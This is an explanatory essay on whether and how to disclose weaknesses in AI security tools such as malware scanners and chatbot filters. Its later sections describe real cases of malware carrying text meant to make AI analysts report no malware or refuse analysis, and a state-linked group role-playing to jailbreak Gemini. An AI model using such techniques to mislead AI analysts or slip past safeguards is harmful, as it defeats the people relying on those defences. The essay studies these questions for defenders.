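# Publishing the weaknesses of AI security tools: the information-asymmetry argument and the ethics of disclosure

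## What it means to publish the weaknesses of an AI security tool

An AI security tool uses machine learning to detect or block attacks or misuse. Its developers give a program many examples, such as files known to be harmful and others known to be safe, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts most of them correctly, so nobody writes all of the tool's rules by hand. Many malware scanners, which look for software that attackers use to break into, damage or spy on computers, work partly in this way. So do some vulnerability detectors, which search code for mistakes that an intruder could use, and some of the filters that keep a chatbot from helping someone commit a crime.

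In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 77% of organizations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), respond to intrusions and spot unusual user behavior. All AI security tools sometimes fail, and researchers test them to find out when. The ethics of disclosure concerns what someone who finds a failure should do with that knowledge. Publishing it can inform both the people who depend on the tool and people who want to get past it.

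A vendor builds and maintains a malware scanner, and buyers install it on the machines they look after. The scanner also affects people who never chose it, such as the patients whose records a hospital keeps. They bear much of the harm when the scanner misses something, and they can do almost nothing about it. A buyer can change the settings, add a second scanner or switch products, but usually only the vendor can change the model, the trained part of the system. With chatbots, the developer often runs the filter on its own servers, so one company fills both roles.

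Buyers also vary in how closely they examine what they buy. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organizations had some process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. That included 24% that did only a single assessment. Roughly a third had no process. The question covered all AI tools, so the figures for security tools alone could be better or worse.

### What a weakness evaluation measures

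A weakness evaluation measures when and how often an AI system fails against someone trying to make it fail. It differs from an ordinary accuracy test, which uses inputs that were not chosen to make the system fail.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 3.2 million files that allows something close to both kinds of test. The dataset draws on VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. Those products combine signatures, which match a file against known malware, with heuristics (rules of thumb) and machine learning, which are meant to catch new or altered malware. The ordinary test set holds 606,000 files submitted over 12 weeks, half of them malicious. A separate "challenge" set holds 6,315 malicious files that none of the products flagged at first, and a tool that scores well on the ordinary set may still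 score poorly on this one.

No product flagged those 6,315 files in the first scan, so Joyce and colleagues relied on a second scan at least 30 days later. They labeled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products then flagged it, and benign if none did. The challenge set therefore contains only malware that some scanners later caught, not malware that every scanner still misses. Any count of a scanner's misses has the same problem, because the tester needs some other way of knowing what the scanner should have caught.

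In a hypothetical case, a university team buys a widely sold AI malware scanner and tests it on 1,000 files known to be malicious and chosen to resemble what a determined attacker would send. The scanner flags 600 and passes 400 as safe. In the vendor's tests on everyday malware, it missed about one file in a hundred. The vendor and its customers, who include hospitals and small firms, do not yet know about the team's result.

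The team found a miss rate of 40%, but this does not mean that 40% of the malware sent to a hospital gets through, because many attackers take less trouble than the team did. A buyer also needs to know the rate of false alarms, since a scanner that flagged every file would miss nothing and be useless. Adjusting the scanner's sensitivity changes both rates. The miss rate also goes out of date because, as Joyce and colleagues note, a classifier does worse on malware newer than the files it learned from.

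Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that results from different papers often can't be compared. If a second team tested a rival scanner on different files and measured 25%, that result wouldn't show that the rival was safer.

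### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits

Much of the thinking about disclosure comes from software security, where what gets disclosed is usually a vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. In practice, a software vulnerability is a specific fault. Suppose the scanner's program accepted updates without checking who had sent them. An engineer could identify the missing check, write it, and send every customer a patch, a small update that would remove the fault from each machine that installed it. Once a vulnerability is public, it can also have a CVE record, which is the standard identifier for that particular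 vulnerability, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

The 400 missed files show a different sort of problem, a model weakness, which is a tendency to fail that is measured as a rate. No engineer can point to the line of code that causes it, because the scanner classifies each file using a very large number of learned values in combination. The vendor can lower the rate by retraining the model, perhaps to 15%, though this may cause more false alarms. Getting the rate to zero is much harder. According to Vassilev and colleagues, all of the more promising defenses against evasion lose some accuracy in exchange for robustness, and building models that resist evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem."

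A model weakness may affect more than one product. CERT/CC once issued a notice about every classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, because all of them are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. The center then had to work out whom to notify, since the method's inventors had not installed it anywhere and there was no list of the companies that had.

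An exploit is a working means of attack. For ordinary software, CERT/CC defines it as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists. An exploit for a model weakness can be much simpler, such as a single file that the scanner reliably lets through. For a chatbot, it may be a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy and paste. Describing a failure in an AI tool can therefore come very close to giving readers the means to cause it.

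People in the field do not agree on these words. MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses, uses "weakness" for an underlying condition that can produce vulnerabilities in many products, and "vulnerability" for a specific instance in one of them (*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*). Neither term fits a 40% miss rate well. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, prefer "flaw" as the broadest term for reports about AI, and define it almost exactly as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability. They define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and say that safety engineers use the first word and security people the second. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AI still has no widely accepted standard for categorizing its weaknesses.

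This confusion matters in practice because a vendor may decline reports of a model weakness that it does not regard as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies. Policies that dealt with AI problems accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time and reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time. Both are ways of getting a language model to do what it should not. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads, and the system wrongly treats that text as instructions.

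### Dual-use findings

Dual-use means useful for both protection and attack. Security people mostly apply the term to tools. A program that breaks into a network can help the network's owner find the gaps before a criminal does, but it can also help the criminal find them. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 prototypes that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out such break-ins under test conditions. The papers on 13 of them discussed ethics in some form.

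Information can be dual-use in the same way. The scanner's vendor could retrain its model on the 400 missed files, but a criminal could also send those files to a hospital. Even much vaguer information can be dual-use. MITRE concedes that any public discussion of security weaknesses may help an attacker, but it still publishes its catalog. How much a finding would help attackers or defenders depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers release.

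### Five levels of detail

CERT/CC observes that disagreements about disclosure are usually about when a report comes out, how much detail it includes and who receives it. Detail is the easiest to overlook because people often speak of "publishing a weakness" as though it were a single act. The university team could publish any of the following.

| Level | What the public learns | In the scanner case |
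|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That a weakness exists | The scanner passes malicious files that it should flag |
| 2. Rate | How often the tool fails, and in what test | It passed 400 of 1,000 files |
| 3. Class | The general class of failure | Most of the missed files belong to one broad category |
| 4. Inputs | The exact inputs that cause the failure | The 400 files themselves |
| 5. Tool | A working tool that causes the failure | A program that turns out new files the scanner will pass |

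The first three levels describe the weakness. Publishing the exact inputs would give readers exploits, and publishing the tool would give them a way to produce more. But the levels overlap. A miss rate broken down by type of file gives a clue to the class of failure, and a skilled reader who has the 400 files can often work out what they have in common. A team can also skip a level, such as by naming the class of failure but withholding the rate.

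Software researchers already release findings in different levels of detail. CERT/CC writes that some reports only warn of a general vulnerability in a named product, while others include "proof of concept" code that shows how to attack it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* defines limited, or partial, disclosure as withholding such code and other technical details while still telling users enough to protect themselves. The purpose is usually to slow attackers down while a fix is under way.

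Practice in AI research is just as mixed. Joyce and colleagues published digital fingerprints and detailed descriptions of their files, including the evasive ones. They withheld the files themselves but released code that lets anyone with a VirusTotal access key download the originals. By the time of publication, a number of antivirus products already caught all the malicious files, which is not true of the university team's 400. Of the 16 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, ten released their full code, three included only example instructions to the model, two offered the code on request and one released nothing. Those papers describe tools for attacking computer systems in general, so someone who has just found a way past one company's scanner may not follow the same practices.

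### Three disclosure policies

A disclosure policy determines when a weakness is revealed and to whom. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes at once, without giving the vendor time to fix the problem first. Some finders do not contact the vendor at all; others, CERT/CC notes, do so on the same day or shortly before. In software security, the term usually also implies publishing complete details, including exploit code. But a finder can publish immediately without releasing everything. The university team, for example, could announce its 40% result tomorrow without telling the vendor first, and still withhold all its files.

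Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from disclose.io, gives that deadline as 90 days in most of the industry. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Older texts call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure." CERT/CC avoids that name because vendors use "responsible" to mean that finders wait to publish, while finders use it to mean that vendors act quickly.

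Under permanent secrecy, the public never learns of the weakness. The finder may tell nobody, or may report it to the vendor on the understanding that it stays private. In an arrangement between permanent secrecy and coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately and the vendor alone decides whether to publish anything. Most bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, still require this arrangement, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*. A vendor may also warn only its own customers, in confidence. It is hard to tell how well secrecy works because, as CERT/CC points out, the cases that would show it are by definition not public.

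## The information-asymmetry argument, premise by premise

The main argument against secrecy, known as the information-asymmetry argument, is that adversaries already know of a weakness and defenders do not, so publishing it helps defenders more. People made this argument about locks long before anyone wrote software. In 1851, an American lockmaker named A. C. Hobbs opened a lock made by the English firm Chubb. He then took up a challenge from another English firm, Bramah, which for many years had displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Three arbitrators gave Hobbs up to 30 days. He opened the padlock after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days, and Bramah paid under protest.

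In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), edited by Charles Tomlinson, Hobbs and Dodd called it a fallacy to oppose open discussion of lock security because it might teach thieves their trade. Rogues, they wrote, "know already much more than we can teach them." If a lock was less secure than its owners believed, dishonest people would probably be the first to exploit it, so honest people needed to know too. Hobbs and Dodd compared this with reports on how sellers adulterated London's milk. Timid people feared that the reports would spread the practice, but the milkmen already knew how to do it, and the reports taught buyers to be more careful. Hobbs and Dodd also argued that publicity would push inventors to make better locks.

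The makers did respond. Chubb altered its lock after the method of opening it became public. Bramah took its padlock apart, found it inferior in three respects to its current locks, improved it and put it back in the window with the challenge renewed. The claim about thieves has less support. Hobbs and Dodd gave no evidence that any thief could open the Bramah padlock, and it took an expert 51 hours, which suggests that few could. Even thieves who know a good deal about picking locks may not know the weakness of a particular lock. Hobbs was also selling locks of his own, which gave him a commercial reason to expose the weaknesses of other people's.

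### From ciphers to software

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that the security field grew to distrust any system that relies on hiding how it works.

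Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the whole design and to make security depend on the key, which users can replace. It does not require anyone to publish the design, and it is not a factual claim about what real enemies know. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. The principle also presupposes that engineers can build a system that stays secure once the enemy understands it. The vendor of a malware scanner with a 40% miss rate can assume that attackers know everything about the scanner and still have no way to stop them all.

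The full-disclosure movement turned the old point about thieves into a policy for software. In the early years of computer networks, people who found vulnerabilities usually told only the vendor. Later CERT/CC began to check reports and alert vendors, but it published nothing until a fix existed. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, and that many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years. In 1993, Bugtraq gave frustrated users an alternative, a mailing list where they could discuss vulnerabilities openly and in full detail.

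Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, defended the list, which his company helped to run. He found two faults in quiet reporting. The honest person who reports a vulnerability is often not the first to find it, and attackers sometimes had exploits for months or years before the vendor heard anything. Exploits also tended to surface between the report and the patch. Rauch thought users were better off knowing about an unpatched problem, partly because people on the list often supplied stopgaps. But much of his case depended on which vulnerabilities attackers were using, and he admitted that this was very hard to tell.

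Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy." He listed five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that attackers wrote after researchers had demonstrated the vulnerabilities. Schneier accepted that attackers learned from such publications but argued that the gains were larger, because vendors had begun to fix vulnerabilities quickly. He still opposed easy-to-use attack tools and the publication of hard-to-fix vulnerabilities in critical systems such as air traffic control.

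*AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, makes a current version of the argument. It concedes in its ethics section that malicious actors could use the framework too, but argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate, "leaving only malicious actors with sophisticated tools for scoping systems for vulnerabilities." This is nearly the argument about rogues and locks, but it concerns publishing testing tools in general, so a researcher could accept it and still withhold a particular finding. *AVISE* recommends coordinated disclosure for whatever its users find.

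### The four premises

These versions leave some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Adversaries know of the weakness, or soon will.
2. Defenders do not know of it.
3. Publication adds little to what attackers can do.
4. Defenders who learn of the weakness can act on it.

The conclusion is that publication lowers expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome weighted by how likely that outcome is.

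The premise that adversaries already know the weaknesses does not justify publication by itself, though most people who use the argument rely almost entirely on it. Suppose every attacker already has the 400 files that the university team's scanner missed. Publishing the files would do no harm, since no attacker would learn anything. But it would also do no good if the hospitals already knew about the files, or if neither they nor the vendor could act on the information.

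"Adversaries know" is also usually true of only some adversaries. For example, one well-funded criminal group may have known about the scanner for a year, while a thousand less skilled criminals still don't know about it. Publishing the files could then add a thousand attackers, even though it was true that adversaries already knew. Whether publication adds little therefore depends on what share of adversaries already has the knowledge and how much the others could do with it.

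Some good arguments for publishing weaknesses don't depend on adversaries already knowing them. *False Prophets* (2026) examines possible failures in world models, which simulate an environment so that an AI agent can plan in it. To its authors' knowledge, no publicly available agent yet relied on a world model. They published so that developers could add defenses before anyone exploited the failures, and they left out complete examples of attacks. Their argument depends on defenders having a head start, which is nearly the opposite of an information asymmetry that favors attackers.

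Another common defense is that the information is already public. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces how software developers use AI models that the hosting site Hugging Face had already flagged as security risks. Its authors reason that they disclosed no new vulnerability. Readers can check this defense, unlike one that relies on what criminals know in private. But defenders could have read the public warnings too, which weakens the case that the paper helps them. The authors still have a case if few defenders read the warnings, or if the study's account of how developers use the flagged models helps defenders more than attackers.

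*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests detectors of prompt injection, argues both that the weaknesses fit limitations already described in the literature and that defenders need the findings so that they don't trust the detectors too much. Both claims can be true if attackers follow the research more closely than buyers do, but the paper's ethics section offers no evidence that attackers do.

Publication may help attackers more than a little. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that other people build on the programs researchers release. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software vulnerabilities made attacks spread faster than limited disclosure did.

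### Swire's two-by-two model

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire built a model to work out when computer security people are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when soldiers are right that loose lips sink ships. When Swire announced the model to a mailing list on full disclosure, he wrote that both clichés are often wrong.

The model has two variables. One is how much disclosure helps attackers by showing them something they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix a problem or alerting more of them to it. Each variable can be low or high, which gives four cases.

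| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, programmers publish their code, and outsiders find and repair the flaws. In the military case, an army that published the locations of its land mines would learn little from outsiders and tell the enemy a great deal. In the information-sharing case, the knowledge is valuable to both attackers and defenders, so the sender tries to reach only trusted defenders. Disclosing information already in the public domain changes little for anyone.

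Under the information-asymmetry argument, a finding belongs in the open-source case. The scanner team's findings might not all belong there. Buyers would learn something important from the 40% miss rate, and attackers could do little with it. The 400 files would help both the vendor and criminals, so they are a candidate for information sharing. If the vendor could do nothing with the files, they would belong in the military case.

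Sharing with defenders alone is hard to arrange. Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq for many years, complained that one group with early access to CERT's warnings was open, at least in theory, to any criminal with a business name, a post office box, a website and $2,500 a year. Swire concluded, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his article (*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*), that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when no authority can order defenses to be put in place. A scanner has many outside users, but its vendor may be able to send them all a retrained model. If the vendor chooses to do so, it comes close to acting as such an authority.

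Swire also explained why secrecy works less well for much of computer security than for an army. A hidden defense works best against a first attack. If attackers can probe it easily and repeatedly, they learn what the defender is hiding. Firewalls and mass-market software allow this, and a scanner that anyone can buy and run at home probably does too. A chatbot's filter is a less clear case, since the developer runs it and may notice the probing.

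In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog), the security specialist Adam Shostack praised Swire's model but doubted that anyone could estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire had compared the open-source view with the theory that stock prices already reflect all information, public or private. On that view, attackers already know everything relevant, so disclosure cannot help them. Shostack objected that attackers don't need to know everything, only enough, and that outsiders can hardly tell how well the underground market in such knowledge works. Swire replied that if attackers need only enough, there is less reason to keep things from them. That is correct, but it doesn't show how many attackers have enough.

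### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

"Low" and "high" give a researcher little guidance. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, divide each side into factors that someone could investigate.

For attackers, the first factor is counterfactual possession, which is whether they would get the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it themselves or hear of it from one another. The second is whether they could understand and use the publication, which depends on their skill and on how complete it is. A program that works at once takes much less skill to use than a description. Some defensive knowledge also converts easily into attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system's design, which can help people avoid detection, and AI security tools are largely detection systems.

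Publication adds most for attackers of intermediate skill, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." More capable attackers may not need the publication, and less capable ones may not be able to use it. Working code extends this zone to people with very little skill. Researchers who cite government hackers as proof that adversaries already know are therefore citing the attackers for whom publication matters least.

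Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have learned of the problem anyway, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. By these measures, publishing software vulnerabilities tends to help defenders. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find vulnerabilities on their own fairly often. Together, these facts make a reasonable argument for publishing, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

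In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use. The researcher thought there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a clash of cultures, but the locksmiths also had a practical point, because locks can't be updated by download as software can, and owners would have had to change them building by building.

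In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Some researchers who released similar models defended their choice with arguments from software security: malicious actors could build their own model anyway, defenders needed to study the threat, and security through obscurity did not work. Shevlane and Dafoe's main warning was that nobody could assume these arguments would hold for AI. For example, a criminal who fakes a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploits the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

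This conclusion applies only partly to AI security tools. Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mainly of AI as a means of attack and of the damage it could do to social life. A malware scanner is a digital product that a vendor can retrain without asking society to change its habits. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system." In this respect, a scanner looks more like a master-key lock than ordinary software, because retraining lowers its miss rate but doesn't eliminate misses. A vendor may therefore be able to distribute a fix easily even if it works poorly.

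### A model with invented numbers

The quality of the fix matters. Schneier (2000) described a vulnerability's "window of exposure" as a curve of danger over time, which rises as more people learn to exploit the vulnerability and falls as users install the patch. He wanted to make the area under the curve as small as possible. Secrecy reduces that area by limiting how many people know about the vulnerability, and publicity is meant to reduce it by shortening the time until the patch.

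This example uses invented numbers and covers 12 months. One unit of harm is the harm all attackers together would do in one month without a fix. A share *k* of attackers knows of the weakness if it isn't published, and publication raises that share to 100%. The vendor needs two months to make a fix, which cuts harm by 80%.

- **Silence:** The informed share attacks for the whole year and no fix arrives. The harm is 12*k*.
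- **Immediate publication:** All attackers are active for two months without a fix, which costs 2. For the other ten months the fix leaves 20% of the harm, which costs another 2. The total is 4.
- **Notice to the vendor, then publication at the fix:** Only the informed share attacks during the first two months, which costs 2*k*. All attackers then face the fix for ten months, which costs 2. The total is 2*k* + 2.
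- **Notice alone:** If the vendor fixes the weakness just as well without publicity, the harm is 2*k* before the fix and 2*k* after it, or 4*k*. If the vendor does nothing, the harm is 12*k*, the same as for silence.

The table gives the results when half the attackers already know about the weakness and when only a tenth do. Its last two columns repeat the calculation for a fix that cuts harm by only 20%.

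| Policy | 80% fix, *k* = 0.5 | 80% fix, *k* = 0.1 | 20% fix, *k* = 0.5 | 20% fix, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Immediate publication | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Notice, then publication at the fix | 3 | 2.2 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Notice alone, vendor fixes it | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Notice alone, vendor does nothing | 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

Both kinds of publication are better than silence when the fix is good and half the attackers already know about the weakness. If only a tenth know, silence is better, because publication informs the other nine-tenths and even a good fix doesn't make up for that. With the poor fix, silence is better in both cases, so publication can make matters worse even when half the attackers already know.

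Silence and publication at the fix result in the same harm for the first two months. After that, silence results in harm of *k* a month, where *k* is the share of attackers who already know the weakness, while publication results in whatever share of the harm the fix leaves. Publication at the fix therefore does less harm only if *k* is larger than the share of harm that remains. More than 20% of attackers must already know with the 80% fix, and more than 80% with the 20% fix. If retraining cut the miss rate of the university team's scanner from 40% to 15%, and harm fell in proportion, 37.5% of the harm would remain, so more than 37.5% of attackers would have to know already.

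Two of the assumptions bias the comparison against publication. First, the informed share may grow during the year, which is what "or soon will" means in the first premise. If it rose steadily from none to all, total harm would be 6 with silence and about 2.2 with publication at a good fix. Second, publication may not inform every attacker. Releasing only a miss rate might enlarge the informed group slightly or not at all. With the 80% fix, publication at the fix is better than silence if the informed group becomes less than five times as large. For publication to remain better with the 20% fix, the group can grow by no more than a quarter.

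Much of the case for publication depends on whether publicity causes the fix, as the table's results for notice alone show. If the vendor would fix the weakness just as well without publicity, notice alone does better than either kind of publication whenever some attackers are still uninformed. If the vendor would do nothing without publicity, notice alone is no better than silence. With the good fix and half the attackers informed, publishing at the time of the fix is better than notice alone as long as the chance of a fix without publicity is below 75%.

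Publication may also have benefits that the model leaves out, because the model includes only the vendor's actions. Hospitals that read about the miss rate might add a second scanner, and developers of other scanners might avoid the same mistake. Notifying only the vendor leads to neither. Publishing a finding could therefore be worthwhile even if the vendor had already done everything it could.

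Some vendors probably won't act unprompted. Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, pointed out that a vulnerability hurts users much more than it hurts the company that sold them the software. He thought vendors treated vulnerabilities mainly as a public relations problem, so researchers had to make that problem worse to get them to act. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire also found that a company's interest in disclosing can differ widely from what is best for everyone. But Schneier was a leading advocate of full disclosure, and his history of vendors' inaction gives no figures for how many reports they ignored or how long fixes took.

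Schneier also argued that private notice works because vendors know the researcher can publish, and that it will keep working only as long as that threat is real. A team that reports a weakness quietly may get a quick fix because other researchers have published in the past. If every team kept quiet, the vendor might stop answering. The model misses this effect because it treats each weakness separately.

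## Do adversaries already know?

In the model above, a great deal depends on *k*, the share of attackers who already know of a weakness. Someone who wants to publish can seldom measure that share. The usual substitute is a general statement that adversaries run their own tests in private, and it can mean any of four things:

1. Adversaries test security tools in general.
2. Adversaries test AI security tools.
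3. Adversaries have found this weakness.
4. Adversaries would find this weakness soon.

The first two claims can be true of the university team's scanner while the other two are false. The word "adversaries" also covers very different people. A state agency has money, staff and patience. Organized criminals buy and sell services among themselves. Unskilled individuals mostly use what others have made, so we can infer little about them from evidence about a ransomware gang.

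### A testing service for criminals

There is good evidence that organized criminals test security tools in general. On May 27, 2025, US and Dutch authorities, working with the Finnish police, seized AVCheck, a website where criminals could check whether antivirus products detected their malware before they used it. According to Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement*, Dutch authorities described it as one of the largest such services in the world. The police also took the service's database, which linked its use to known ransomware groups.

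The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used AVCheck and three related sites for more than a decade. Crypting alters malware to make it harder to detect, and criminals often combine it with testing. Such services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on the number of tests. The FBI tied one of the crypting sites to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations.

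Criminals who tested their files on VirusTotal instead would have risked showing them to defenders, because anyone with the right access can download files from it. A private service presumably spared its customers that risk. This is close to the situation in the information-asymmetry argument, where attackers learn how well the defenses work without revealing what they tried.

AVCheck's customers, though, learned from each test only whether certain products flagged a certain file on a certain day. They would have had to run many tests and keep careful records to learn a product's miss rate or what the missed files had in common. A criminal who wants to get one piece of malware into one hospital has little need for either fact.

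At $15, almost anyone could afford a test, but an unskilled person whose file failed could do little except pay someone to alter it. Neither account of the seizure mentions government customers. A state agency could plausibly buy the antivirus products and test them in its own laboratory, where no police force would seize the records, but this is a guess about what an agency would do.

Antivirus products already use machine learning alongside older methods, so AVCheck's customers were testing AI whether they meant to or not. For malware scanners, evidence for the first claim is therefore also some evidence for the second, but the same inference doesn't hold for chatbot filters or programs that check code for vulnerabilities.

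### Malware aimed at AI analysts

Some attackers clearly take AI tools into account. Security teams now use language models to read suspicious files and explain what they do. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a piece of malware whose author tried to exploit this by adding an instruction for any AI model reading the file to report that it had found no malware.

Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded the file anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research gave it to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The rest of the program looked half finished, more like an experiment than a weapon. Check Point Research could only speculate about the author's motives and thought the trick was probably not close to working.

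This attempt failed on both models known to have been tried. It is also weak evidence of private testing, because an author who had tested the text on a leading model would probably have seen it fail. The author may have used a weaker model, not tested the text at all, or included it as a joke.

A more serious case appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data and lets its operator control the machine. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The malware contains text designed to make an AI model abandon or refuse its analysis. This text is much more elaborate than the text in the 2025 file, so whoever wrote it had probably studied how such AI tools work and may have tested it on one.

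But SentinelLABS examined the malware without running it and reports no case in which the text fooled an AI tool, so here too the evidence shows only an attempt. The malware did get past other defenses. A month after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, the engines there that inspect files without running them still did not flag it. The text was written for language models, however, and there is no sign that it contributed to those misses.

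SentinelLABS lists two more pieces of malware with text of this kind, one intended to stop Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code from analyzing it. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), such text can make a badly designed AI scanner refuse to continue or reach a verdict too early, but it is "not a magical bypass" and ordinary detection methods still work. None of these accounts documents a real attack that succeeded because the text misled an AI analyst.

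The evidence on chatbot safeguards is more direct, because the companies that run chatbots can watch people try to bypass those safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea showed particular interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities, and that their efforts began with attempted jailbreaks. One group gave Google's Gemini model an invented scenario and told it to act as a security expert, to get help finding vulnerabilities in devices such as internet routers. So at least some state-linked groups probe AI safeguards. Unskilled individuals can too, since trying a jailbreak may only require copying a paragraph.

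The same report is evidence against any broad claim that adversaries already know the weaknesses. Through early 2026, Google had not seen attackers make a breakthrough against the core security of the most advanced models. They were instead attacking the software around the models, for example by hiding malicious code in widely used add-ons. Google sells such a model, so it has a reason to call it robust, and it can see only the activity its own investigations reach. Still, it sees far more of this activity than most researchers who say attackers are ahead.

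### What it means to have found "this weakness"

A publisher needs the third claim most, but it is ambiguous for a model weakness. Suppose a criminal makes files much like those the university team used, so that each has a 40% chance of getting past the scanner. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five files gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For everyday malware with a miss rate of one in a hundred, the same chance is only about 5%.

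Real files aren't independent, since similar files tend to pass or fail together. Even so, where the miss rate is high, many attackers probably have some file that the scanner misses. They may not know that it misses 40% of such files, or that most of the misses fall into one broad category. An attacker with one working file has no pressing reason to find out. If the vendor retrains the model and the file stops working, that attacker has to start again, while an attacker who understands the category may have several more files ready.

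Whether adversaries "already know" therefore depends on how much detail the team plans to publish. If it wants to release the 400 files, what matters is how many attackers already have files that work as well. If it wants to name the category, what matters is how many have noticed the pattern. Evidence that criminals sometimes get past the scanner supports the claim that attackers have such files much better than the claim that they have noticed the pattern.

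### Do attackers use researchers' methods?

How a researcher found a weakness also affects how likely attackers are to have found it. Many academic attacks on AI models use gradients, calculations from inside a model that show which small changes to an input would push the model toward a wrong answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals do the same. The group included academics and people from Meta and the security company Norton.

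The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then obtained records from a commercial tool that uses AI to recognize phishing pages, which are fake websites made to steal passwords. In July 2022 the tool analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about half of these before they had 100 pages that looked as though someone might have designed them to fool the tool.

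The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, mostly changing or omitting a company's name or logo. Phishers had used some of these tricks for decades, and they still worked to some degree. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers had no reason to use anything more complicated. An executive at the security company Sophos had similarly argued that it made little sense to prioritize an exotic attack when many common ones already got past detection.

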